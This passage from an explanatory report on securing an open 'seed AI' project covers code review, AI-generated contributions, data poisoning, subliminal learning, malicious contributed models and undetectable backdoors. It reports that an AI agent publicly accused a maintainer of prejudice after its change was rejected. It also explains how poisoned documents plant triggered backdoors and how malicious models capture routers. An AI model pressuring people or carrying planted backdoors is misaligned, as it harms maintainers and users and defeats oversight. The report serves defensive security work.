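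These correlations don't show that adding a developer makes a file less safe. Suppose a program has some difficult files that handle network traffic and some simple ones. Many developers work on each difficult file, and 16 percent of those files have a known flaw. Few developers work on each simple file, and 1 percent of those have a known flaw. The files with many developers are then 16 times as likely to have a known flaw, even if the number of developers makes no difference.

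Closer scrutiny could produce the same pattern. In *The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security*, Ruohonen and Ramadan (2025) examined nearly 400,000 PHP packages and found that those with reported vulnerabilities were generally more popular. Popular code may attract more people who look for flaws. If having more people look at code helps find bugs, the files that the most people look at should have the most *known* bugs, so these studies can't settle the question.

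*An Empirical Investigation of Socio-technical Code Review Metrics and Security Vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Tejeda et al., 2014) is more useful because it looked at reviewers instead of authors. It analysed 159,254 code reviews from Google's Chromium browser and 667 flaws found after release. Files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously helped to review security fixes. This too is a correlation, but it suggests that a seed AI project should care more about who reviews a change than about how many people do.

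Newcomers probably need the most attention. *When a patch goes bad* (Meneely, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2013) traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to the 124 changes that caused them. A change was twice as likely to cause a vulnerability if its author was new to that code. The harmful changes were also more than twice as large as others on average, so projects have reason to ask newcomers for small changes.

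Having more contributors doesn't always harm software quality, though. Meneely, Rotella and Williams (2011), in *Does adding manpower also affect quality?*, followed a Cisco networking product for five years and found that larger teams and steady growth preceded periods of better quality. Quality tended to fall after the team's growth had accelerated, and growth could easily accelerate in an open seed AI project that suddenly became famous. *Linus's Law*, a study of GitHub projects, reports that files with more developers had more programming flaws in seven Java projects. It finds no such link in nearly a hundred Python projects, where it used the number of forks as a proxy for the number of developers.

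Qu (2026) analysed 125,000 bugs in the Linux kernel, one of the most closely watched programs in the world, and found that they had gone unnoticed for 2.1 years on average. The claim that many eyes find every bug quickly is therefore false if taken literally. A seed AI could go through a great many versions before anyone noticed such a bug.

### The University of Minnesota patches

In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested the Linux kernel's reviewers by submitting a few deliberately flawed changes under false names, without asking the maintainers' permission. After this became widely known, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, stopped accepting contributions from the entire university in April 2021. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

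The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board concluded that the kernel's developers had caught or ignored all the deliberately invalid changes. Volunteers then rechecked 435 earlier contributions from people at the university, nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong. They judged 349 correct, found 39 that still needed fixing, and found 25 whose mistakes had already been fixed.

At least 64 ordinary changes, about 15 percent, had passed review with mistakes in them, while none of the planted ones did. Review may therefore have been less reliable than the planted changes alone would suggest. The experiment also took a lot of volunteers' time and damaged the reputation of innocent colleagues. A seed AI project could test its reviewers more fairly by getting their consent first and having someone ready to stop any planted change before it is merged.

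### Submissions from machines

Maintainers first received overwhelming numbers of worthless submissions made with AI, and later overwhelming numbers of good ones. During 2025 curl received so many reports of imaginary security flaws that Stenberg stopped offering rewards for security reports on 1 February 2026. He had also asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but according to LWN, they stopped admitting it after three or four reports.

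By April the worthless reports had mostly stopped. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15 to 16 percent described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. The better reports were harder on the maintainers in one way, because a good report can take hours or days to assess. Some people told Stenberg to ignore any report that involved AI. He replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the reports were usually accurate, so ignoring them would leave curl's users exposed.

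Proposed code changes also increased. In *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026, Stenberg complained about contributors who sent long AI-written explanations, and suspected that some didn't understand their own changes. curl now limits each contributor to two undecided changes at a time, whether or not they used AI.

The same tools also brought in useful help. By 21 November, curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, a record. Of the 14 who had contributed at least ten changes, five were newcomers. Stenberg welcomed this, but he had to spend more time on reviews. In his 5 December newsletter, he wrote that people still approve every change to curl, with help from AI reviewers.

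Some contributors are now AI agents. In February 2026 an agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. A volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it, and the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Wearing down Lasse Collin, the maintainer of XZ Utils, took several fake accounts, and anyone could now automate that kind of pressure.

community.computer, a network based on Karpathy's autoresearch, keeps agents further from the official code. They run experiments and publish the results, anyone can rerun them, and a person submits the best improvements. A seed AI project could adopt this division and also require a named person to answer for each agent. Its limits should then apply to the person, since someone with 50 agents would otherwise get 50 times the allowance.

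AI can review code too, but its reports still need checking. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that searches open-source programs for security flaws, sent curl's maintainers 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) says the maintainers judged five to be real vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested repair would have created the vulnerability it warned about. A seed AI that automatically installed every repair its reviewer proposed would have introduced that vulnerability into its own code.

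### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic's public records show how far repairs have fallen behind. The company has used its Claude models to search hundreds of open-source projects since before it launched Project Glasswing, a security programme, in April 2026. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May figures. The November figures come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) updates occasionally.

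| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one tripled. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, and the outside security firms it employs had checked only 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94.2 percent of those to be real. Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity", so it began sending unchecked findings to projects that asked for them.

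Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, takes a harsher view. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only the 217 fixes marked in Anthropic's detailed ledger. By that count, the ledger gained 15 fixes and more than 1,600 duplicates between September and November. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the rest of the ledger consists of 4,866 flaws reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn.

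The dashboard's total of 629 is probably closer to the truth. It includes repairs by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic, and Garrity's own search found 442 officially catalogued flaws that people credit to the company. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, also accepts only some of his criticism. By either count, most of the reported flaws had no known fix.

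Some of them may not need one. Of the 45 reports to curl, 41 described real problems, a share close to the firms' 94.2 percent, but the maintainers thought only five affected security. They still had to read all 45, and 11 of the bugs remained unfixed two weeks later. Then another 25 reports arrived, and the maintainers put them off until after curl's next release.

A seed AI project would face the same imbalance with its own code. If the project is open, its unfixed flaws are more exposed, because attackers can surely run the same tools on the public code, as Stenberg says.

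### Ten reviewers and 1,000 changes

Suppose again that a seed AI project receives 1,000 changes a month, 20 of them harmful. Its ten reviewers can each do 40 careful reviews a month, so they cover 400 changes. If they choose these at random, they will see about eight of the harmful ones, and if they catch 95 percent of those, they will miss about 0.4 a month. The other 12 are among the 600 changes that nobody has reviewed carefully. If the project accepts any of these that pass the automated tests, and the tests stop half of the harmful ones, about six harmful changes get in every month, compared with one if reviewers checked every change carefully.

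The project has several ways to deal with this, and all of them cost something.

- **Make the rest wait.** The queue grows by 600 a month and reaches 7,200 within a year. Honest contributors will give up or start a fork.
- **Review faster.** Each reviewer takes on 100 changes and spends 40 percent as long on each. If they then catch 70 percent of the harmful ones, six a month still get in.
- **Limit submissions.** If the 1,000 changes come from 200 people, a limit of two each per month brings the total down to 400. But an attacker with 100 fake accounts can add 200 more, and would then be responsible for a third of everything the reviewers have to read.
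- **Put the dangerous changes first.** If 100 of the changes affect training, tests or the review software, two people can check each of them. That takes 200 reviews and leaves 200 for the other 900 changes.

The last option is probably the best, combined with a limit that fake accounts can't easily get around. But the xz attacker hid the backdoor in test files because nobody thought those files needed careful review. The 200 spare reviews should therefore go to changes picked at random, so that attackers can't count on any part of the project going unreviewed. AI reviewers could check everything else, although how much protection they give depends on their error rates.

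### Trusting the build

Even a perfect review of the source code that programmers write can miss a flaw in the program that people run. A program called a compiler turns source code into a binary, the form that a computer can run. Developers usually build each new compiler with an older one.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that a corrupted compiler could insert a backdoor into other programs as it compiles them, and could insert the corruption into every new version of itself. Anyone who read the source code of the compiler or of the other programs would find nothing wrong.

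Reproducible builds are one defence. Developers remove everything that makes a build vary, such as the build date, so that the same source code and tools produce exactly the same binary. Several people can then build the program on their own machines and compare the results. If the official binary differs, somebody may have tampered with the machine that made it.

This wouldn't have been enough to expose xz's backdoor, because everyone who built the program from Tan's release package would have got the same infected result. They would also have had to compare the package with the public code, which lacked part of the backdoor. curl's rules cover both of Tan's hiding places, since outsiders can recreate its release packages and the project doesn't allow unreadable binary files in its code.

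Reproducible builds don't solve Thompson's problem if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler. David A. Wheeler developed a test for this kind of corruption, called diverse double-compiling. It starts with a suspect compiler that has supposedly been used to compile its own source code.

1. Compile that source code with a second, unrelated compiler. If the second compiler is sound, the new binary will do what the source code says, though it won't be identical to the suspect one.
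2. Use the new binary to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the two binaries match, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, so reviewers can rely on what they read there. The test works only if builds are reproducible and the second compiler doesn't have the same corruption.

A seed AI has a problem much like Thompson's, because each version helps to build the next and could pass on a flaw that appears nowhere in the readable code. Diverse double-compiling can protect the project's compilers, but it doesn't work on the AI. Repeating a large training run seldom produces exactly the same weights, and two different models given the same task will write different code, so a mismatch doesn't prove there is a flaw. The project could at least use unrelated models to review each change and ask a person to look wherever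 they disagree. Models and data from outsiders need further checks.

### Insiders at closed companies

A closed company can interview its contributors, check their backgrounds and sue them, and a Sybil attacker would need to get hired many times. But a single impostor can still get in. In 2024 KnowBe4, an American security-training company, hired a software engineer who had passed four video interviews and a background check but turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen identity. The company noticed only when the new employee's laptop began loading malicious software.

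Real employees can do damage too. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had fired an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model, though it said press reports had exaggerated the harm. *An Insider Threat Activity in a Software Security Course* (Krutz, Meneely and Malachowsky, 2015) lists defences against insiders, including giving people only the access they need, removing it when they leave, reviewing their code and watching for suspicious activity. An open project can apply all of these to its maintainers, but it has less power over someone who has left, because they can keep a copy of everything.

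Closed companies have a clearer advantage in getting flaws fixed, because they can order their staff to do it, while the maintainers of an open-source project like curl can only ask for volunteers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports more than 18,000 repairs to the company's own systems, and 629 known patches for the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. The two figures don't measure the same thing, since nobody outside the company knows how serious the internal issues were or how many remain.

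Closed companies also have too much code for people to read closely, and Anthropic relies partly on its automated reviewer. If that reviewer misses something, only a colleague or an invited inspector can notice. Freund had no role in xz Utils, but he could find out why his logins were slow because its code was public.

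## Accepting data and trained models

A programmer can usually work out what a code change does by reading it. Data is harder to review, because a document's effect depends on the rest of the training set and on how the training goes. Nobody can work out what a contributed model does by reading its weights. The xz attacker hid part of a backdoor in test files that reviewers couldn't read, and an attacker could similarly hide one in a model's billions of weights.

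A backdoor in a model is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. No line of code describes this behaviour. Poisoning means corrupting a model by contributing harmful training data, which can plant a backdoor or shift the opinions in its output.

### How many bad documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. Such a requirement would protect large models, because most attackers couldn't supply 0.1 percent of a huge training set. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

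They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured how random the output was by its perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random text. A rise of 50 meant the output had noticeably degraded.

With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor didn't work reliably in any model. With 250, it worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents were only 0.00016 percent of their training data. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for this dilution by learning from fewer examples.

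They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a trained model to a purpose. Here the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

Spot checks are a poor defence against so few poisoned documents. Suppose an open project takes ten million documents from outsiders, 250 of them poisoned, and volunteers read 10,000 chosen at random. The volunteers have about a 22 percent chance of reading even one poisoned document, and they may not recognise it.

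The main experiment provides less evidence about serious harm. The team chose gibberish because it is easy to measure right after the first stage of training, and they didn't test whether the backdoor would survive realistic safety training. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant.

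### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the first stage of training and kept every later stage clean. They turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer, and gave it 32 tries at each test request. With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, produced the attacker's command at least once for 93 percent of requests. The figure was 52 percent for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13 percent for one with 0.6 billion.

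Without the trigger, the models almost never produced the command. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability, with averages of 58.5 and 58.3 percent for the largest models, so a project that tested only for ability would have accepted them.

This backdoor took roughly half a million poisoned documents, or 0.1 percent of the training text, which is far more than 250. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses in single runs, using a rarer trigger. The agent produced the dangerous command for 20 percent of requests at the full dose, and still did so with 2,500 documents, but for only 1.4 percent of requests.

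Some other experiments are more encouraging. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. The same kind of training had almost no effect on the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents, perhaps because it was planted earlier. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one brand over another and found that clean fine-tuning removed more of it from larger models. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40 percent of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 percent.

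So greater model size made one planted behaviour more durable and another less so. A seed AI project would probably use a much larger model than any of these, and it shouldn't count on later training to remove behaviours planted through its data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Data filters can only remove what a person or program can recognise as harmful. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a way for traits to get past such filters, called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything else and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student often came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

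In the original experiments, the preference for owls passed from teacher to student only if both came from the same base model, the general-purpose model that developers adapt by fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer in either direction between OLMo and Qwen, two unrelated model families.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the condition. In a simplified version, both models start with weights *θ*, and training has moved the teacher a small distance *δ*, to *θ* + *δ*. On an input *x*, their outputs then differ by about *J*(*x*)*δ*, where *J*(*x*) records how much each output changes when each weight changes. One training step that makes the student's output more like the teacher's moves its weights by a positive multiple of *J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)*δ*. To see whether this is towards the teacher, multiply it by the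 teacher's own movement:

*δ*ᵀ*J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)*δ* = |*J*(*x*)*δ*|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, even if *x* is a request for more numbers. If the student starts from different weights, the two models have different *J*s and the argument fails. The theorem covers only one small step, so it explains the tendency better than the size of the effect.

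The size of the effect varies a great deal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, called it fragile. It disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's weights, and usually when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. It occurred when they trained an adapter, a small add-on that leaves the original weights unchanged, and they thought medium-sized adapters passed on traits best.

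Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected that last finding. Once they had tuned the training speed for each adapter size, students with the smallest adapters generally picked up the teacher's trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student with the smallest adapter named cats as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student whose weights were all trained. With far more data, students trained the second way also picked up the trait. This is bad for open projects, because adapters are the cheapest way for volunteers to train a large model.

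Models can pass on more than a fondness for animals this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French for 23.5 percent of those requests and never for requests with a man's name. In a chess game that models could win only by cheating, students trained on a cheating teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original model. In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next piece of text, which an ordinary text file doesn't contain. But training on plain text alone raised another student's accuracy at counting letters from 27 to 60 percent.

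Researchers disagree about how well filters work. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), paraphrased text passed on a liking for dolphins about as well whether the text contradicted that liking or was unrelated to it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report poisoned data that survived 11 defences and worked across different models. They recommend examining the trained model as well as the data. Feng, Springer and colleagues note that this data still contained faint traces of the planted preference, which people and models could often spot. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that found and blocked subliminal traits without making the student model worse at its task, though the published examples are animal preferences.

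A seed AI could easily meet the condition for subliminal learning, because each version may generate training data for the next and both may come from the same base model. A bad trait could then pass from one version to the next through data that no reader would object to. If the project publishes its weights, volunteers can also fine-tune their own copies and submit data generated by those copies. Starting each version from an unrelated base model would weaken the effect, but would also discard much of the training the project had already paid for.

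### Combining strangers' models

Contributors can also send whole models. In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng and colleagues tried 14 ways of combining models that researchers had sent them. Some methods route each question to one model, others have the models exchange or merge answers, and others merge their weights. Performance rose by 29 percent on average as the number of models went from two to 32. Variety accounted for some of that gain, since the most varied sets of eight models did about 14 percent better than the least varied.

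The group then tested what happens when contributors are malicious. They started with six honest models, added two that others had trained to misbehave, and measured the percentage of correct answers:

| How the models worked together | Truthfulness | Refusing improper requests | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A router picks one model | 65 → 19 | 47 → 13 | 86 → 46 |
| Models revise their answers after reading the others' | 66 → 63 | 28 → 29 | 83 → 82 |
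| Another model merges the best answers | 65 → 65 | 30 → 31 | 89 → 89 |

The router lost up to 73 percent of its accuracy. It sent 82 to 93 percent of the questions to the two malicious models, although they were a quarter of the pool. It chose models by reading descriptions that contributors had supplied, so a project that uses a router should write the descriptions itself, from its own tests. The two methods that pooled answers were barely affected, but they were already much worse at refusing improper requests.

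Feng and colleagues also let one contributor fill several of the eight places with copies of the same model, and measured how far the system's opinions moved towards that model's. With the router, they moved all the way, even with a single copy, so a ban on duplicates wouldn't have protected it. The method that merges the best answers was also captured in most cases, although it had resisted the malicious models. A method that searches for good mixtures of the models' weights moved between 40 and 80 percent of the way. The router's whole shift was from 1.1 to 1.8 on a scale from −2 to 2, so small differences between the methods may be noise.

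Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Among Us*, added one malicious model to five honest ones and tried eight ways of combining them. On average, performance fell by about 7 percent on reasoning and 8 percent on safety. Routers again did worst, with one losing 35 percent overall. Averaging the models' next-word predictions caused no loss on average, and neither did adding a model's weights to the mix only if measured performance improved.

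Yang and colleagues then tried two kinds of defence for routers and for models that exchange answers. In one, the system protects itself, for example by having the models vote on which of them to exclude. In the other, a supervisor from outside the pool scores the models' first answers and shuts out the worst. On average, the systems returned to 96.8 percent of their original performance with a supervisor, and to about 4.5 percentage points less without one.

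Those figures make the defences look a little better than they are. In the same tests, the undefended systems kept about 84 percent of their original performance, counting anything above the original level as 100. Safety also recovered less than other abilities. On the test of refusing improper requests, the defended systems averaged 89 percent of their original score, and the worst reached only about 75 percent. The study included no tests of these defences on merged weights. A supervisor protects the system only if the supervisor itself is trustworthy, so no contributor should be able to replace it.

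### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that no test can find every backdoor, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as most experts believe. They studied classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) trained by someone the user has no reason to trust. That person can use a secret key to change the model's answer by slightly altering the input.

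Let *M* be an honest model and *M*′ a version with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test *T* that runs in a reasonable time,

|Pr[*T* accepts *M*] − Pr[*T* accepts *M*′]| ≤ ε(*n*)

where *n* is the length of the key and ε(*n*) shrinks faster than 1/*n*ᵏ for any fixed *k*. In other words, a practical test does hardly better than guessing. The paper proves two main results of this kind:

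- **Tests that can only question the model.** Any classifier can contain a backdoor that such tests can't detect. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Finding an input that sets off the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature.
- **Tests that can also read the weights and training data.** Here the main proof covers only a simple kind of network, trained by a method called random Fourier features. It assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. The dishonest trainer uses clean data and follows the method, but tampers with the random numbers.

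Neither assumption has been proven, but as of late 2026 nobody was known to have broken either. The first requires only that one secure signature scheme exists, so it can still hold if particular schemes fail. The second is connected to lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The best-known quantum shortcuts for lattice problems rely on extra algebraic structure that the problem behind this assumption doesn't have.

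The theorem rules out a practical test that can certify any stranger's model as free of backdoors. It doesn't show that poisoned documents produce undetectable backdoors, or that a large language model can hide one from somebody who examines its weights. It also doesn't rule out removing a backdoor without finding it, which Goldwasser and others showed in 2024 is possible for some kinds of learning problem.

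The safest option is to ask contributors for their training code and data instead of the finished model. The project can then train the model itself, using its own random numbers. This protects against a dishonest trainer but not against poisoned data. Training the model is also expensive, and if contributors have already paid for the training, the project loses much of what they were offering.

### From submission to official version

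A project can't find every bad contribution, so it also needs to limit the damage from the ones it misses. It can take each contribution through five steps.

| Step | What the project does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Writes down where the contribution came from and how someone made it | False statements by the contributor |
| Quarantine | Keeps it on isolated machines during checks | Behaviour that waits for an unknown trigger |
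| Limit per contributor | Caps how much one person can supply | One person with many accounts |
| Trial training | Trains a model with the contribution and another without it | Harm that the tests don't measure, or that appears only at a larger scale |
| Retained copies | Keeps earlier weights, data and settings | Harm that began before the oldest copy, or that nobody has noticed |

A provenance record should include the sender, the date, the original source and a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file). If a model wrote the data, the record should name that model and its base, because subliminal learning is more likely when the model being trained shares that base. For contributed weights, the record should also list the training data and code. A hash shows that the file is the one the contributor sent, but not that the contributor described it accurately.

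The record is most useful after something goes wrong. Suppose version 3 of a seed AI trains on a poisoned batch of data, and the maintainers find out at version 7. If versions 3 to 6 each wrote training data for the next version, the maintainers have to delete the batch and also use the record to find all of the data those versions wrote, along with every test or experimental result that depended on it.

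During quarantine, the project should accept weights only in file formats that hold nothing but numbers and labels, such as safetensors, because some older formats can run code when someone opens the file. If a model wrote the contributed data, testing that model directly may reveal a trait that is hard to see in the data, as *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* suggests.

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers have to choose their documents first, and defenders can then examine both the data and the trained model. An open project loses part of this advantage if it publishes all its filters and tests, since attackers can check their documents against them before submitting. The project could reasonably keep some tests private until after each acceptance decision, even if it does everything else in public.

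A cap on documents per contributor works best when it is lower than the number that does harm. In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, 100 poisoned documents weren't enough to plant the backdoor, so a cap of 50 would have stopped any single account from planting it. One person with five accounts could still have supplied 250, which was enough. The cap therefore needs an admission rule that makes extra accounts hard to get, and it should also limit the number of documents from any one source.

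Trial training measures what a contribution adds:

value of *i* = score with everything − score with everything except *i*

Feng and colleagues measured each contributed model's value to the group, averaging over several ways of combining the models. They found almost no link between this value and the model's own test score, so a good test score is not a sufficient reason to accept a model. For a seed AI, the scores should cover safety as well as ability.

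Testing 64 contributions one at a time takes 65 training runs, including one on the full set. If the full set is harmful, the project can save time by training on half of it, keeping whichever half causes the harm, and halving again. This finds a single bad contribution in six more runs.

But halving fails when several contributions are harmful only in combination. If five contributors each supply 50 of 250 poisoned documents, each half may contain too few to have any effect. A trial on a tenth of the data has the same weakness, because it would include only about 25 of the 250. A trial on a small model might also miss a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted, which was seven times as successful in a model with 4 billion weights as in one with 0.6 billion. Projects should therefore repeat the most important tests on the full-sized model before it replaces the official version.

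The project should keep the last version of the model trained without the contribution, so that it can go back to it if those tests fail. It should also keep the data, settings and random numbers needed to repeat the training.

### What closed laboratories share

Closed laboratories also train on text written by strangers, because they collect much of their training data from the public web. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment under a web page could end up in a training set. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4 percent of them. They simulated posting comments to avoid polluting real sites. The software that extracts text from pages kept 72 percent of the simulated comments, and standard filters then let through 5.5 percent of the remaining pages.

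A posted comment therefore had about a 4 percent chance of getting in. Across all the pages, commenters could reach about 0.13 percent of the documents, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of a recent open training set. A closed laboratory may have better filters than those in the study, and it can keep them secret. Someone who submits documents directly to an open project doesn't need a crawler to find them, and can often see which ones the project accepted.

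Closed laboratories also buy fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, and they train new models on text generated by their older ones. They can more easily avoid contributed weights, although a company that builds on someone else's published model takes the same risk as an open project.

Hu and colleagues conclude that developers can't guarantee clean data, and that checking an agent's actions before it carries them out is the more practical defence. An open project and a closed laboratory can both do this by limiting what an agent may access and asking a person to confirm risky commands. These checks would have stopped many of the commands in Hu and colleagues' experiment, whatever the trigger, but they wouldn't stop an agent from writing a subtly worse training set for its successor.

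## Accepting computation and experimental results

People who have no code, data or models to offer can still lend a seed AI project their computers or share what they have learned from experiments. Training a large model takes more computing power than most open projects can afford, so borrowed machines could be among a crowd's most valuable contributions. The project then has to rely on numbers computed on other people's machines. It can check some of them with little computation, but it has to repeat the work to check others.

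### How strangers' machines train one model

In a data centre, the chips training a model normally exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Decentralised training makes do with the internet by having machines communicate less often and send less each time. A round of training has four steps:

1. Every participant starts with the same weights.
2. Each one trains its copy for a while on its own share of the data. The difference between the old weights and the new ones is its update.
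3. Each participant compresses its update and sends it to the others.
4. Everyone combines the updates by the same rule, usually an average, and so arrives at the same new weights.

In symbols, with *R* participants,

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ − *α* · (1/*R*) · Σ *C*(Δᵣ)

where *θ*ₜ is the shared weights in round *t*, Δᵣ is participant *r*'s update, *C* is the compression and *α* sets how far the weights move.

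The largest such run up to March 2026 produced Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights. Training went in rounds of 30 steps, as Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B*. A participant sent only the 64 largest numbers from each block of 4,096 in an update, and rounded them heavily, which made the update more than 146 times smaller. Each machine saved what it had left out and added most of it to its next update. With 20 participants, a round took 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication.

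Participants didn't need anyone's approval, but they needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which few volunteers own. On average, 24.4 participants sent updates in each round, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them. At least 70 accounts contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues treat this as the minimum number of participants because accounts can change hands, but one participant can hold several accounts, so the true number could be lower.

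Covenant-72B trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, in a run paid for with digital currency. By the usual estimate, training took about 5 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Some AI laws use this measure to decide which models to regulate. The model answered 67.1 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as much text and released in 2023, scored 65.6 percent. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 percent and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3 percent.

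That model is far behind the best models of 2026. Clark judged in *ImportAI 449*, an issue of his AI newsletter, that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024. He estimated that it used about 160 chips, compared with tens to hundreds of thousands for leading models. Marin's largest model, which used 768 donated chips, has more than seven times as many weights. So far, open models trained on one donor's chips have been larger than those trained on a crowd's machines.

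If decentralised training catches up, maintainers will lose some of their control over forks, because people who want to run an untested change could recruit machines elsewhere.

### Paying for useful updates

Covenant-72B's participants earned tokens of the Bittensor network, so they had a reason to fake the work. A system called Gauntlet decided which updates to use and how much each participant earned. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, had first tried it on a model with 1.2 billion weights. Gauntlet scores an update by how much it improves the model:

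score = *L*(*θ*) − *L*(*θ* − *β*Δ)

Here *L* is the model's error in predicting a sample of text, *θ* is its current weights, Δ is the update, and *β* is a small number that limits how much of the update the test applies. If the error falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. Scores vary a lot from round to round, so Gauntlet ranks participants against one another and keeps a running rating of each, as chess federations do for players.

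A participant could get a good score without training by copying someone else's update. Gauntlet therefore assigns each participant some text to train on, then measures how much their update improves the model on that text and on other text. Only an update trained on the assigned text should help more with that text than with the rest.

In the earlier run, a participant's pay rose with the square of their score. An account scoring 10 might earn 100 units, while ten accounts scoring 1 each would together earn only 10, so anyone who wanted money did better to put all their machines behind one account. But someone who wanted influence had an incentive to split their machines across several accounts, because the 15 top-ranked updates were weighted equally in the average.

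Gauntlet could score only five participants per round in that run, so at least ten of the 15 updates were accepted based on their senders' past ratings and quick checks, such as whether they had arrived on time and in the right format. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that one bad update can be accepted before its sender's rating falls, and that some malicious behaviour may go undetected.

For a seed AI, undetected behaviour is the bigger worry. The score measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, which a backdoor needn't affect. The models that Hu and colleagues poisoned did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so an update that planted a backdoor might earn its sender a good score and payment.

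A project that pays for its computing power also depends on whoever controls the payments. Covenant AI accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending its payments, and he replied that he had no power to do so, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

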